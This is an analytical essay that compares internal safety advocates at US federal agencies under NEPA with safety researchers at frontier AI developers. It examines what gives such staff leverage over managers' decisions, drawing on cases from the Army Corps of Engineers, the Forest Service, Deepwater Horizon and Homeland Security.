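# Public agencies and private AI developers as employers of internal safety advocates

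## Internal safety advocates and the question to ask of their employer

Internal safety advocates are employees assigned to find harms in their employer's plans and to argue for changing those plans. Unlike inspectors or regulators, who examine an organisation from outside, they draw a salary from it and answer to its managers.

US federal agencies began hiring biologists, hydrologists and planners as internal safety advocates after 1970, when a new law required the agencies to describe in writing how their dams, roads and other projects would affect the surrounding land and water. Companies that build advanced AI now employ researchers in a similar position, who test new models for dangerous abilities and write the safety reports published with a release.

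Very few internal safety advocates can stop a project. They can find a problem and argue about it, but someone with a budget and a deadline decides what to do. Whether the finding changes that decision depends partly on its quality and partly on facts about the employer that an outsider can check.

### What NEPA requires of an agency

The agency jobs stem from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. It was the first federal statute to use the impact statement, according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, an overview by ACUS, the federal body that studies agency procedure. NEPA creates an assessment duty, a legal obligation to study and record the likely harms of an action before or while taking it.

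Suppose an agency of civil engineers wants to build a dam. Under the current text of U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), the agency first determines whether it must write an environmental document. It doesn't have to if the dam falls under a categorical exclusion (a class of actions that an agency has exempted from individual study) or if the agency has no discretion to consider the environment in its decision. If the dam has no reasonably foreseeable significant effect on the environment, or if the significance of its effect is unknown, the agency writes an environmental assessment of at most 75 pages. If a significant effect is reasonably foreseeable, it must write an environmental impact statement, the detailed report that the act requires for major federal actions that significantly affect the environment.

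A large dam would almost certainly need the full statement. The agency announces that it is preparing one and asks the public to comment on impacts and alternatives. Its staff then describe the foreseeable effects, the harms that would be unavoidable if the dam were built, and any federal resources the project would permanently commit. They also compare a reasonable range of alternatives, including not building the dam. Before making the statement, the head of the agency must consult and obtain comments from any other federal agency with legal jurisdiction or special expertise. The statement and comments go to the President, the public and the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that NEPA created, and accompany the proposal through the agency's review. Congress has since capped the statement at 150 pages (300 for projects of extraordinary complexity) and set a two-year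 deadline, which the agency can extend.

Congress placed the duty on agencies and "the responsible official", without mentioning biologists. But it also told agencies to take an interdisciplinary approach that uses the natural and social sciences, and an office staffed by dam engineers cannot do that. In *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?*, a Legal Planet blog post, the environmental law scholar Eric Biber argues that to study what the dam does to fish, the agency has to hire fisheries scientists, who probably care about fish and will bring that view into the agency's discussions. Serge Taylor described such analysts at the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service in his 1984 book *Making Bureaucracies Think*.

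NEPA leaves the final decision to the agency. An agency may publish a finding that a dam will wipe out a salmon run and still build it, so long as no other law forbids it. The Supreme Court restated this in May 2025, describing NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" in a line quoted by JD Supra, a legal news site. The case concerned an 88-mile railway in the Uinta Basin. Environmental groups and a Colorado county had challenged the federal board that approved the line, and an appeals court threw out both the impact statement and the approval, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of NEPA Review*. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. It held that the board did not have to study upstream and downstream projects separate in time and place from the railway, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure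 Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025).

### What safety staff do at an AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *California SB 53* (2025) defines the term more precisely as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the law's heavier duties apply to large frontier developers.

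These companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the risks they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a person with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards before it deploys such a model. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian law and a European code of practice. That document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for the details of who decides.

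A system card is a report on a model's tests and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. SB 53 requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a system card that contains the required information counts as one.

Safety researchers produce the material for all of this. In the first, beta version of its framework, OpenAI made its Preparedness team responsible for research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting risks, and reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 version, the group reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether to deploy it. Outside organisations called external evaluators also test developers' models or check their safety claims. The best known is METR, a nonprofit.

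### Advice that a manager can decline

Suppose a researcher finds, nine days before a launch, that a model sometimes gives a novice usable help with a dangerous pathogen. She wants three more weeks of testing. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for that testing or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The same leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and may decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board, which is also part of the company, can reverse the decision.

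The fisheries biologist is in much the same position. Her name need not appear on the impact statement, which belongs to the responsible official, and she also works to a deadline. If the agency misses it, the project's sponsor can petition a court, which will set a new schedule, normally of no more than 90 days. *Obama's Challenge* (2009), an article on the use of science in environmental policy, cites surveys that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, ran at environmental regulatory agencies between 2005 and 2007. Many of the scientists believed that others ignored, misused or improperly overrode their work. These are the scientists' own impressions, and a regulator's staff may differ from a dam builder's. Still, the purpose of these agencies was to protect the environment, so one would expect them to treat scientists' advice better than a dam builder would.

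There is a decent argument for leaving the last word with the manager. A biologist sees the cost to fish and may not see the town that needs water. Congress accepted this in NEPA itself, where the government's duty to protect the environment has to be "consistent with other essential considerations of national policy". Advice without a veto can also do some work. Biber, drawing on the legal scholar Brad Karkkainen, notes that an agency can avoid writing a full impact statement by shrinking a project's effects in advance. (It can also drop useful work, such as thinning a forest to reduce fire risk, for the same reason.)

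An advocate without a veto can still matter if overruling her has consequences, so it would be a mistake to look only for a veto. Usually someone outside her employer has to impose those consequences. Outside leverage is the influence an advocate gains because an outsider can act on what she found.

### Six questions for any host

Whether an advocate has outside leverage depends on the answers to six questions, which apply to both dam-building agencies and AI companies.

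1. Where does the advocate's authority to assess come from? An agency cannot repeal NEPA. OpenAI wrote its own framework and can rewrite it, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that it was doing so. The team behind the framework was no more permanent. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage, records that OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups.

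2. Who can dismiss the advocate, and on what grounds? Most private employees in the United States work at will, which means that either side may end the employment at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. The question is a live one at OpenAI, which fired three safety researchers in 2026 for what it called a breach of trust, while the researchers blamed their safety work, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

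3. What does speaking cost? An employee can keep her job and still lose by talking. A confidentiality agreement may expose her to a lawsuit, or much of her pay may sit in shares that she does not yet own.

4. Can an overruled warning become known? Agencies keep an administrative record, the documents that the agency relied on, which a court examines when somebody challenges the decision. If the biologist's memo is in that file, a lawyer can find it. A developer's nearest equivalent is the system card, and the developer chooses what goes into it beyond the legal minimum.

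5. Who can enforce the duty? In judicial review, a court examines whether an agency followed the law and gave adequate reasons. A private right of action is a private party's legal entitlement to sue over a breach of a statute. A citizen suit is a lawsuit that a statute lets private people or groups bring to enforce a public duty, even one that the government would rather leave alone. If a single public official holds all the power to enforce, the advocate depends on that official's interest and budget.

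6. Does the assessment come before the decision? An impact statement has to travel with the proposal while the agency is still reviewing it. SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report on the day it deploys the model.

Good answers to some of the six questions are of little use without good answers to the others. A court cannot review a warning that nobody wrote down, and a scientist with a secure job cannot affect a launch if her report arrives after it. None of the questions tests whether the advocate is right. An employer could do well on all six and still employ an alarmist, and outsiders would then delay a sound project because of her warnings.

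The six questions have a precedent in *Assembling Accountability*, a report from the research institute Data & Society. The report compares impact assessments in fields from the environment to human rights and finds ten components common to all of them, including a time frame, public access, and a source of legitimacy. The six questions focus on the employee who carries out an assessment rather than on the assessment itself, so they cover job security and the consequences of speaking up separately.

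### Why "public" and "private" are rough labels

Agencies will often give good answers and companies bad ones, but an agency's staff can lose these conditions without changing employer. All eight justices who took part in the railway case agreed on the result, and five of them supported an opinion by Justice Kavanaugh that told courts to defer substantially to agencies over impact statements. The law firm Hogan Lovells judged that the decision fundamentally altered judicial review of these documents. An agency biologist's job was the same in June 2025 as in April, but a court had become less likely to act on a gap in the analysis.

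The distinction between public and private employers can also be unclear within a single project. The National Environmental Policy Act now lets a project's sponsor prepare the impact statement under the agency's supervision, so the person who studies how a dam would affect fish may work for the company that wants to build it. The agency must evaluate the statement independently and take responsibility for it.

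Companies can also acquire conditions that they did not start with. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own published framework and, within 30 days of making a material change, to publish the new version with a justification. Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. How long each condition lasts depends partly on its source, since California imposed the duty to comply and Anthropic volunteered the access.

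A legislature that wants to supply more of these conditions cannot simply apply NEPA's approach to companies. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) argues that only the firm has the expertise and information to assess its own system, so any such law leaves it a good deal of discretion, which it will use with profit and liability in mind. Selbst expects assessment duties to struggle, at least in the short term, to make firms reduce harm early. He is more hopeful about the resulting documents, because policymakers can learn from them even when compliance is incomplete. The value of such a document to a safety researcher whose manager has overruled her depends on whether it contains her objection and who else gets to read it.

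## How environmental analysts became hard to ignore inside agencies

In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), Serge Taylor argued that analysts inside an agency can win changes to a project if people outside it can attack weak analysis, because the manager then depends on the analysts to get the project through. For example, a manager can overrule a biologist and still need her to write the environmental review's chapter on fish.

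### How an analyst gets something to trade

The process starts when NEPA leads a dam-building agency to hire fisheries scientists and gives them a budget. *Agency Responses to NEPA* (Andrews, 1985) quotes Major General Frank Koisch, director of civil works at the Army Corps of Engineers. Koisch told Congress in 1971 that the Corps didn't really have the authority to spend money and time on the environment, beyond studies centred on economic development, until NEPA.

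The agency then has to circulate a draft statement for outside comment. A fishing club, a state wildlife department or a university ecologist can respond. If the chapter on fish lacks detail, they can say so publicly, urge another agency to withhold a permit, or sue.

The manager could write that the dam's effect on salmon will be minor, but he could not defend that claim against a hostile ecologist. The biologist could, if she believed it. She can tell him that she cannot write a defensible chapter about the current design, but could write one about a dam with a fish ladder and larger summer water releases. He must then either change the project or defend it in public without his expert. If he changes it, perhaps nobody outside the agency will ever learn that she asked.

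A biologist who writes a chapter of an environmental review has limited bargaining power with the project's manager. Suppose, for illustration, that he thinks a weak chapter would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a year's delay, which would cost $10 million. A strong chapter is then worth about $2 million to him, and she can ask for changes that cost up to that amount. If nobody outside the agency is likely to read the chapter closely, it is worth almost nothing to him, however good her science is. The Supreme Court's 2025 railway ruling told courts to defer to agencies, which presumably weakened biologists' bargaining power.

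This is why Taylor held that insiders and outsiders needed each other. The biologist knows where the data are poor and which design changes are cheap, and she can raise them before the engineers have finished drawing. But she works for the manager, while the fishing club is independent and can threaten him with delay, although it usually arrives late and knows only what the agency has published. Mandelker (2010), in *The National Environmental Policy Act*, summarizes the factors Taylor used to explain why the law worked in some places and failed in others. They were the analysts' autonomy and influence, the internal pressures that shaped an agency's reaction to environmental information, and whether internal and external pressures to comply reinforced each other.

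Schlanger (2013) argues in *Offices of Goodness* that outside reinforcement is similarly crucial to the influence of federal offices that promote a value in tension with their agency's main mission, such as civil rights in a security department.

In *Debate within and debate without* (1979), Sally Fairfax and Barbara Andrews questioned how much the outsiders were needed. They argued that environmental protection had advanced through changes in the premises behind decisions, such as a new interpretation of the Mineral Leasing Act, rather than through writing and reviewing impact statements. They also thought that the range of views inside agencies could by then fully reflect the range outside. That may well have been true, but an agency can employ people with every possible view of a dam and still build it as the engineers first designed it. The new interpretation also came about under NEPA,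 when agencies already faced outside challenge, so it is weak evidence that insiders could have managed alone.

### The Corps, the Forest Service and a slower agency

Taylor tested his theory by comparing the Corps of Engineers with the Forest Service. Mandelker calls the study the most careful and comprehensive review of NEPA's influence on federal agencies, and says it found a moderately positive effect. Both agencies manage land or water, so the comparison offers little evidence about, for instance, a bank regulator. NEPA also applied to every federal agency at once, so there was no similar agency without it to serve as a control. Congress passed other environmental laws in the same years and public opinion was shifting, and these changes may explain some of what looks like the analysts' influence.

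The Army Corps of Engineers was an unlikely agency to embrace environmental analysis. Andrews describes it as an engineering agency of about 30,000 people, mostly civilians, under some 250 military engineers. Yet it asked for money and staff to carry out NEPA, and between April 1970 and May 1971 it sent its field offices detailed instructions three times, including notes on what was wrong with the statements they had submitted. By 1974 it required environmental analyses as detailed as its engineering studies. Andrews attributes this to outside political pressure rather than to any commitment among the agency's leaders. An agency's biologists can therefore gain influence even if its managers don't share their concerns, as long as the managers worry about someone who does.

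Mazmanian and Nienaber (1979), in *Can Organizations Change?*, also studied whether the Corps could change, looking at public participation as well as environmental protection. Their answer was broadly yes. This supports Taylor's account, but it covers the same agency in the same decade, so it cannot show that other agencies would respond the same way.

Evidence from the Forest Service shows that insiders deliberately used outsiders. *Social Impacts, Politics, and the Environmental Impact Statement Process* (Friesema and Culhane, 1976) reports that the agency sometimes highlighted the deficiencies of a developer's project in its own draft statement and prompted likely critics to comment. Their comments then "compelled" the agency to impose stricter controls than it could have justified otherwise. It did this to restrict access to mines in wilderness areas and to limit increases in logging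 that its superiors had ordered. The method worked because drafts reached people whom forest managers seldom met. In 1973 environmentalists and their allies made up 7 per cent of the public contacts of 28 district rangers but wrote a quarter of the comments on the agency's statements. Loggers, developers and similar interests made up two-thirds of the contacts but wrote only 17 per cent of the comments.

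Friesema and Culhane describe the agency's actions, many of which its managers may have directed. Whoever controls the draft can invite outside pressure, and that person is often the manager rather than the biologist.

The Soil Conservation Service built small dams and lined stream channels, as the Corps did, but its central mission was conservation. Andrews found that it was nevertheless slow to respond to NEPA. It maintained that the law "reinforces the mission of the Soil Conservation Service", and for at least two years it asked for no new money or staff. Only around 1974 did it redefine its goals and begin ecological training for more than 400 employees. *A Case Analysis of Policy Implementation* (Cortner, 1976) relays Andrews's explanation for the difference between the agencies. The Corps was larger and more autonomous, could change its priorities without endangering its survival,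 and built projects big enough to absorb the cost of extra studies. An analyst has little to bargain over if her employer cannot pay for her position or for changes to the project.

### How often outsiders changed a decision

Over three years, Friesema and Culhane took part in about 100 impact statement processes run by 20 agencies, mostly by submitting critical comments. They estimated that the agencies changed their decisions to some degree in about half of the cases.

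The figure is somewhat suspect because it is a self-reported estimate of success, and "to some degree" could mean anything from a moved picnic site to a cancelled dam. It also may not apply to most commenters, who are not professors with three years to spend on the subject. The individual cases are more informative because they show how a comment got results.

In Idaho, the Soil Conservation Service was unmoved by critics who said its planned watershed project would leave too little water in a trout stream. But the project's local sponsors needed a right-of-way permit from the Bureau of Land Management, another federal agency, and the project ended when the bureau insisted that they maintain the trout fishery. In New Mexico, the Economic Development Administration dismissed criticism of a scenic road through the mountains. After several impact statements and lawsuits, inflation had raised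 the road's cost, and the state's governor and finance board refused to contribute more. A power agency that wanted to seed clouds ran out of time because the comments on its draft required so much new work. It could still have gone ahead if the Council on Environmental Quality had waived a 30-day waiting period, but the council declined.

In each of these cases, the critics persuaded someone whose money or permission the agency needed, or used up the agency's time, without persuading the agency itself. An analyst there could have warned her manager about each of these risks in advance, and the warning would have been about his schedule and budget, which he already cared about.

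The cases mainly support the half of Taylor's theory about outsiders. Friesema and Culhane offer a more general observation in support of the half about insiders. They saw agencies hire people who shared some of the values of the agencies' critics, and add measures to reduce harm before anyone had objected. Agencies even dropped some proposals before the public heard of them.

### Statements that defended a decision already made

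Other early reviewers were much less impressed. Cortner, who gathered their work, concluded that agencies had complied reluctantly and incompletely. In 1972 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined seven agencies and found that none had made the impact statement an integral part of its decisions. Several academic teams reported that agencies wrote statements to justify projects, when the plans were difficult to change.

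Friesema and Culhane agreed, and thought the reason was that the Corps was already committed to its projects. It could take ten years to get from planning a project to building it. By the time its staff wrote the environmental impact statement, the agency had invested years of work and some of its reputation, so it argued for the project. In one draft, the Corps counted the flooding of a pine grove as a benefit of a dam because the trees would no longer release "noxious emissions into the atmosphere".

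According to Cortner's summary, the legal scholar Joseph Sax thought that an agency's employees, consultants and sister agencies would probably not challenge its preferred solution. If he was right, Taylor's biologist has a strong bargaining position but doesn't use it, perhaps because she wants a promotion or likes her colleagues.

The forecasts in these statements could also be poor. The Forest Service made an arithmetical error that overstated demand for a ski development by 600 per cent. For the New Mexico road, the Economic Development Administration estimated new business from a postal survey that 5 per cent of merchants answered. Friesema and Culhane focused on social and economic claims, where they thought the work was weakest, and found the natural science better documented, so their examples don't show how often impact statements as a whole were wrong. But the ecological forecasts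 may have been poor too. According to Mandelker, NEPA's drafters assumed that agencies could predict environmental effects, but ecosystems have turned out to be too complex to make much of this easy.

Friesema and Culhane found the statements very bad but still believed that half of the decisions had changed. They explain that agencies rarely improved the documents in response to criticism, and that an agency that did improve a document was less likely to alter the decision. This makes sense if an agency can answer a critic by repairing either the project or the text, and the text is usually cheaper. A long and well-referenced statement may therefore mean that the analysts spent their time defending the original plan.

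The Council on Environmental Quality's *A Study of Its Effectiveness After Twenty-five Years* (1997) called NEPA a success because agencies now took a hard look at the consequences of their actions and involved the public. But the council oversees NEPA, so it was not a neutral judge, and an agency may take a hard look at a project and still not change it.

### The Minerals Management Service before Deepwater Horizon

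On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP off Louisiana, killed eleven people. The well released nearly five million barrels of oil before engineers sealed it. *Through Another's Eyes* (Doremus, 2011) points out that the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that oversaw offshore leasing, had produced all the environmental documents the law required.

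The documents badly underestimated the risk of a spill. In its 2007 statement on the national leasing programme, the agency based its analysis on the average size of past spills in the Gulf of Mexico, which was 1,500 barrels for a platform. The Deepwater Horizon spill was more than 3,000 times larger. The agency had used the same method in its previous statement, in 2002, and did not ask whether the historical record still applied as companies moved into deeper water. It assumed that oil from a deepwater blowout would not reach the coast and would rise to the surface, where crews could deal with it by standard methods. Its only basis for assuming the oil would rise was a single Norwegian experiment at a depth of less than 1,000 metres.

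Former officials of the Minerals Management Service acknowledged that their mission, especially in the Gulf, was to speed up drilling. That explains only part of the error, because the Corps existed to build dams and its managers still had to make concessions. Doremus focuses more on why nobody outside the Service caught the error, since several other agencies reviewed its work and none warned of a blowout. She argues that outside review works only if the reviewers understand why their task matters, concentrate on the parts of the analysis that count, and have the right expertise. These reviewers met none of those conditions. They lacked the right expertise, for example, because a wildlife agency's staff may know a lot about turtles but nothing about the valves on an oil well.

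The reviewers also had little to alert them to the problem. Federal rules from 1978 had required a worst-case analysis in some circumstances, but by 2007 the law no longer explicitly required one. Doremus wants to restore the requirement. She concedes it might not improve an agency's own decisions, but thinks a frank account of the worst case would show outside reviewers where to look. Offshore drilling law also made late objections difficult. Once a company held a lease, the government had 30 days to review its exploration plan and could reject it only on narrow grounds.

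Taylor's theory fits this case rather well. A scientist in the agency who doubted the spill estimate could have offered her manager a better one, but he did not need it. The old estimate had already passed outside review once, and nobody with the power to delay a lease was likely to question it, so she would have been asking him to use hers as a favour.

### What separated the successes from the failures

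Neither an agency's sympathy for the environment nor its legal mandate explains the pattern. A dam builder moved faster than a conservation agency, and NEPA bound all of these agencies. Compliance with other assessment duties varies too. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* reports that federal agencies have complied very inconsistently with a 2002 duty to assess the privacy effects of new technology.

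The clearest difference between the Forest Service and the Minerals Management Service is that the Forest Service's critics understood its analysis well enough to find the weakest point, while the agencies that reviewed the Minerals Management Service did not, at least on blowouts. Friesema and Culhane stress that agencies often dismissed comments that only stated a preference, but had to take a detailed technical critique seriously.

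Critics also needed leverage over the agency. In Idaho and New Mexico, another public body could refuse a permit or withhold money. Where the agency could proceed without anyone else's agreement, critics had to rely on the courts. *The National Environmental Policy Act and Agency Policymaking*, an article in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, treats the courts as the main outside pressure on agency policy, and adds that people had mostly used impact statements to fight over particular projects and local effects. They challenged many highways, for example, but left the highway programme as a whole largely alone. That might help to explain the Gulf case, where the agency made its central error in a statement about a national programme. Few people have as strong a reason to read a five-year leasing plan as a family has to read the impact statement for a road that would run through its house.

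Finally, the agency had to be able to make concessions. The Corps had a large budget and a backlog of several hundred projects, so it could postpone or redesign one of them with little harm to itself. The Soil Conservation Service had far fewer options.

These conclusions rest on a handful of agencies that differed in many ways. The Minerals Management Service also attracted attention because a well blew out. Other agencies may have published equally bad forecasts without having an accident.

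### How to tell bargaining from paperwork

If analysts are bargaining successfully, the best evidence will appear before the draft statement does. *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom* describes a "near miss" effect, in which a project team learns early that its plan would require a difficult permit and redesigns the project to avoid it. Something similar happens under the Endangered Species Act, which makes agencies consult federal wildlife officials. Doremus quotes the Fish and Wildlife Service's statement that a large percentage of projects would have harmed protected species as first planned, and that agencies changed the designs during informal consultation. (That law gives wildlife officials something close to a veto, so their success is not a fair measure of what a biologist can get under NEPA alone.)

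The changes analysts bring about before a draft is published are easy to miss, because the draft describes only the improved project. To find them, an outsider would have to compare the draft with earlier sketches and ask who requested each change. A hydrologist probably had some influence if a road's route moved away from a wetland a month after her memo, but she probably only described the project if the final plan is identical to the first sketch.

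Some of these trades leave a public record. An agency that reduces a project's effects to avoid a full impact statement writes an environmental assessment instead, and Mandelker reports that assessments may outnumber full statements by a hundred to one. When an assessment relies on measures to reduce harm, it records what the agency promised in order to save time. It is worth checking a few years later whether the agency kept its promise, because an agency that never builds a promised fish ladder, for example, has given up nothing for the time it saved.

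The drafts offer a few clues about analysts' standing within an agency. When the Forest Service wanted outside support, it published a project's weaknesses and gave prominence to alternatives that the developer had not proposed. An analyst who can get her manager to approve such material has some standing. Recycled analysis, such as the spill estimates that the Minerals Management Service carried over from one leasing programme to the next, suggests that analysts had less.

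A post on a forest policy blog, *What Do Forest Service Employees Think About NEPA?* (2021), reports that some specialists see NEPA work as writing boring documents that keep them out of the field, while others see it as a way to influence decisions. Both kinds of specialist may work in the same office and sign the same statement. It would help to ask each of them which project last changed because of their advice, and whether the engineers had already finished the design.

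## Checking where the authority to assess comes from

An agency biologist can use her chapter on fish to bargain for a fish ladder only while someone requires the agency to include that chapter. If her manager could cancel it, he would have no reason to agree to the ladder in exchange. It therefore matters who ordered the assessment and whether the advocate's own managers can withdraw the order.

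A statute binds managers until the legislature changes it, but people inside a company can often rewrite its charter, the terms of a board committee or its safety framework.

### What section 102 of NEPA gives an analyst

Section 102 of NEPA requires agencies to use interdisciplinary analysis in planning as well as in decision-making. This gives a biologist grounds to ask to join the early meetings, before the engineers have settled a dam's height. The section also requires agencies to find ways to weigh environmental values not yet quantified, so she can object if an economist leaves a stretch of wild river out of the calculation because it has no price. In 2023 Congress added a duty to ensure the professional and scientific integrity of the analysis.

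An agency head cannot cancel any of this. But Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan point out in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* that NEPA's text made nobody responsible for checking that agencies obeyed. Its drafters apparently assumed that agencies would carry out the law unprompted, but many resisted. The pressure to comply came later, when a presidential order enlarged the powers of the Council on Environmental Quality, which issued increasingly detailed guidelines, and courts began to halt projects with inadequate environmental impact statements.

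Presidential orders are easier to remove than statutes. In January 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14154 revoked the 1977 order behind the Council on Environmental Quality's binding regulations. The council rescinded the regulations within months, but Section 102 of the National Environmental Policy Act remained in force. An analyst who used to cite the council's regulations to her manager now has to cite the statute or her agency's own procedures.

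### Two departments and one kind of chip

Bamberger and Mulligan mainly study the 2002 duty to assess privacy effects, which Congress modelled roughly on NEPA. Agencies must make the assessment before they develop or buy technology that handles identifiable personal information. In its guidance, the White House budget office tells them to identify the risks, discuss alternatives and explain the final design. Two departments bound by this duty wanted to use radio-frequency identification (RFID), in which a reader picks up data wirelessly from a chip.

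The State Department planned to give every new passport a radio (RFID) chip holding the bearer's photograph and printed details. Its published assessment was seven paragraphs long and mentioned neither RFID nor any risk to privacy. Officials had been discussing "skimming", in which a stranger reads the chip without the bearer's knowledge, since at least January 2003. They did not order tests for it until February 2005, several months after the department completed the assessment. After public criticism, the department added a shielded cover, a locking code and encryption, and the passports came out a year late. The department never examined whether a radio chip was a sensible choice.

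The Department of Homeland Security wrote two assessments of its plan to put chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry across land borders. Some of this work was voluntary, because the budget office's guidance let agencies decide whether to assess systems that held only foreigners' data. The assessments came to more than 40 pages and described how the data would move, what could go wrong and how the department would respond. The chip would hold only an identifying number, and the personal details would stay in a database. The department's privacy officer met privacy and immigration groups, whose concerns influenced later assessments and the design.

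Congress had created the privacy officer's post, the first such post in the federal government, in the statute that founded the department. Its first holder, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, reported directly to the secretary, Tom Ridge, and placed privacy staff inside the operating divisions. The statute required her to report to Congress every year. She interpreted this broadly and stopped the department and the White House from editing her office's assessments and most of its reports. With Ridge's support, she also set up a committee of outside experts who could question officials about their projects. At the State Department, the assistant secretary for administration was responsible for privacy along with many other duties, and that post was vacant for over a year from 2005.

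This is decent evidence that a statutory post helps, but it is only one comparison between departments that also differed in other ways. Homeland Security was new and had few established practices, and Ridge happened to support his privacy officer. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute her independence to a mixture of law, personality and circumstance.

Her influence also faded quickly. After she resigned, the post was vacant for ten months, a new secretary moved authority over privacy policy to a central office, and her successor had little experience of the subject. Government figures for 2006 showed that Homeland Security lacked a complete and current assessment for 76 per cent of the systems that needed one. That May, Route Fifty's *State to DHS* (2006) reported that the department was determined to use RFID in a new border card. A technical committee had just condemned using RFID to track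 people, in a report issued through the department's own Privacy Office. State Department officials were advising against long-range chips. Their department had no statutory privacy officer, but it had become more cautious than Homeland Security because outsiders had embarrassed it in the row over passports.

Homeland Security dropped the visitor chips in 2007 because they could not show that the person leaving the country was the one who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the scrutiny begun by the privacy assessment helped expose this flaw, although congressional auditors had also been examining the system.

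### Influence without a veto

Margo Schlanger ran another of Homeland Security's internal offices, the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, from 2010 to 2012. That office is the main example in her article *Offices of Goodness*. Such an office's tools include joining working groups, reviewing documents before the agency approves them, investigating complaints, training staff and reporting to Congress. It may be able to delay a decision but generally can't reverse one.

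The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, was struck by how much these offices achieve anyway. One reason is that they can alert outsiders, so the agency accommodates some objections in advance. Another is that busy managers may never discuss civil liberties unless someone at the meeting is responsible for them. Vermeule concedes that including these offices in meetings does not help against managers who understand the harm and intend it.

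In *Infiltrate the NSA*, an essay on a new civil liberties office at the National Security Agency, Schlanger warns that such an office can fail in two ways. Colleagues may leave it off the distribution list, or they may absorb it, so that its staff get used to approving whatever is under discussion. To prevent exclusion, she proposes a mandate that lists when the agency must consult the office. An adviser instructed to comment on every change that affects privacy can cite that instruction when nobody has invited her, whereas an instruction to "advise the secretary" does not establish which meetings she can attend.

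Schlanger also notes that leaders sometimes want such an office to endorse a programme in public, and the office can ask for changes in return. The NSA's office can rarely bargain this way because its programmes are secret. A safety team at an AI developer may be better placed to do so, since the company wants a credible system card.

Sinnar (2015), in *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive*, is less hopeful about internal advisers. She found that Schlanger's old office had struggled for influence under successive administrations, and had turned some of its work with the public towards the department's counterterrorism aims. She thinks advisers can make small changes to a policy, but seldom achieve more unless the agency's leaders have a political reason to reconsider it. More independent reviewers, such as inspectors general, have a better chance of changing policy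 in her view because they can speak more freely to Congress and the public. But they tend to get involved after the agency has begun to act, so an adviser may still be the only person who can object while a plan is easy to change.

### A mandate with nobody to carry it out

On 21 March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security gutted its civil rights office and two ombudsman's offices, one for immigration detention and one for applications such as visas. The department said the offices had "obstructed immigration enforcement by adding bureaucratic hurdles", according to Roll Call's *Spending bill would solidify Trump cuts in DHS oversight* (2026). That complaint could justify closing almost any office whose job is to raise objections. Common Dreams' *Trump Admin Shutters DHS Watchdog Amid Rampant and Growing Detainee Abuse* reports that a former employee of the civil rights office later told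 a court that the office could no longer carry out "meaningful investigations".

Congress created the civil rights office by statute, and the cuts did not repeal that statute. But in January 2026, a compromise spending bill proposed reducing the office's funding from $43 million to $10 million, which would leave its mandate in place with much less money to carry it out.

The detention ombudsman's office, which Congress had also created, fared worse. It had 118 employees before the March cuts and five afterwards, according to Straight Arrow's *The office meant to investigate abuse in immigrant detention is gone*. A former official told Mother Jones that the office's case managers had visited detention centres every week or two and that detainees could complain to them in person (*Immigrants are dying in ICE detention*, 2026). In May 2026 the department closed the office and blamed Congress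 for not funding it. NPR's *DHS blames funding lapse for shutdown of internal detention oversight* (2026) points out that the funding law had not required the closure. The visits have stopped, though critics may well be right that only Congress can abolish an office it created.

NEPA is harder to weaken by cutting staff because it sets a requirement for the agency's decision. A dam-building agency that fires its biologists must still produce an impact statement before it builds the dam, and it can be sued if the statement is inadequate. Homeland Security did not need the civil rights office's approval to detain anyone, so it could continue detaining people after the office lost most of its staff. A law that creates an adviser is therefore weaker than one that also requires the adviser's work to be done before the agency can act.

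### Who can stop a release at OpenAI and Anthropic

No statute created the safety teams at OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies are public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders who together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue over a failure to strike this balance. A director meets this duty if the decision was informed and disinterested, and if some person of sound judgment could approve it. The form therefore protects directors who want to delay a model for safety reasons, but puts little pressure on them to do so.

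A company can also give the status up. Elon Musk's xAI did so in 2024, as CNBC reported the following year.

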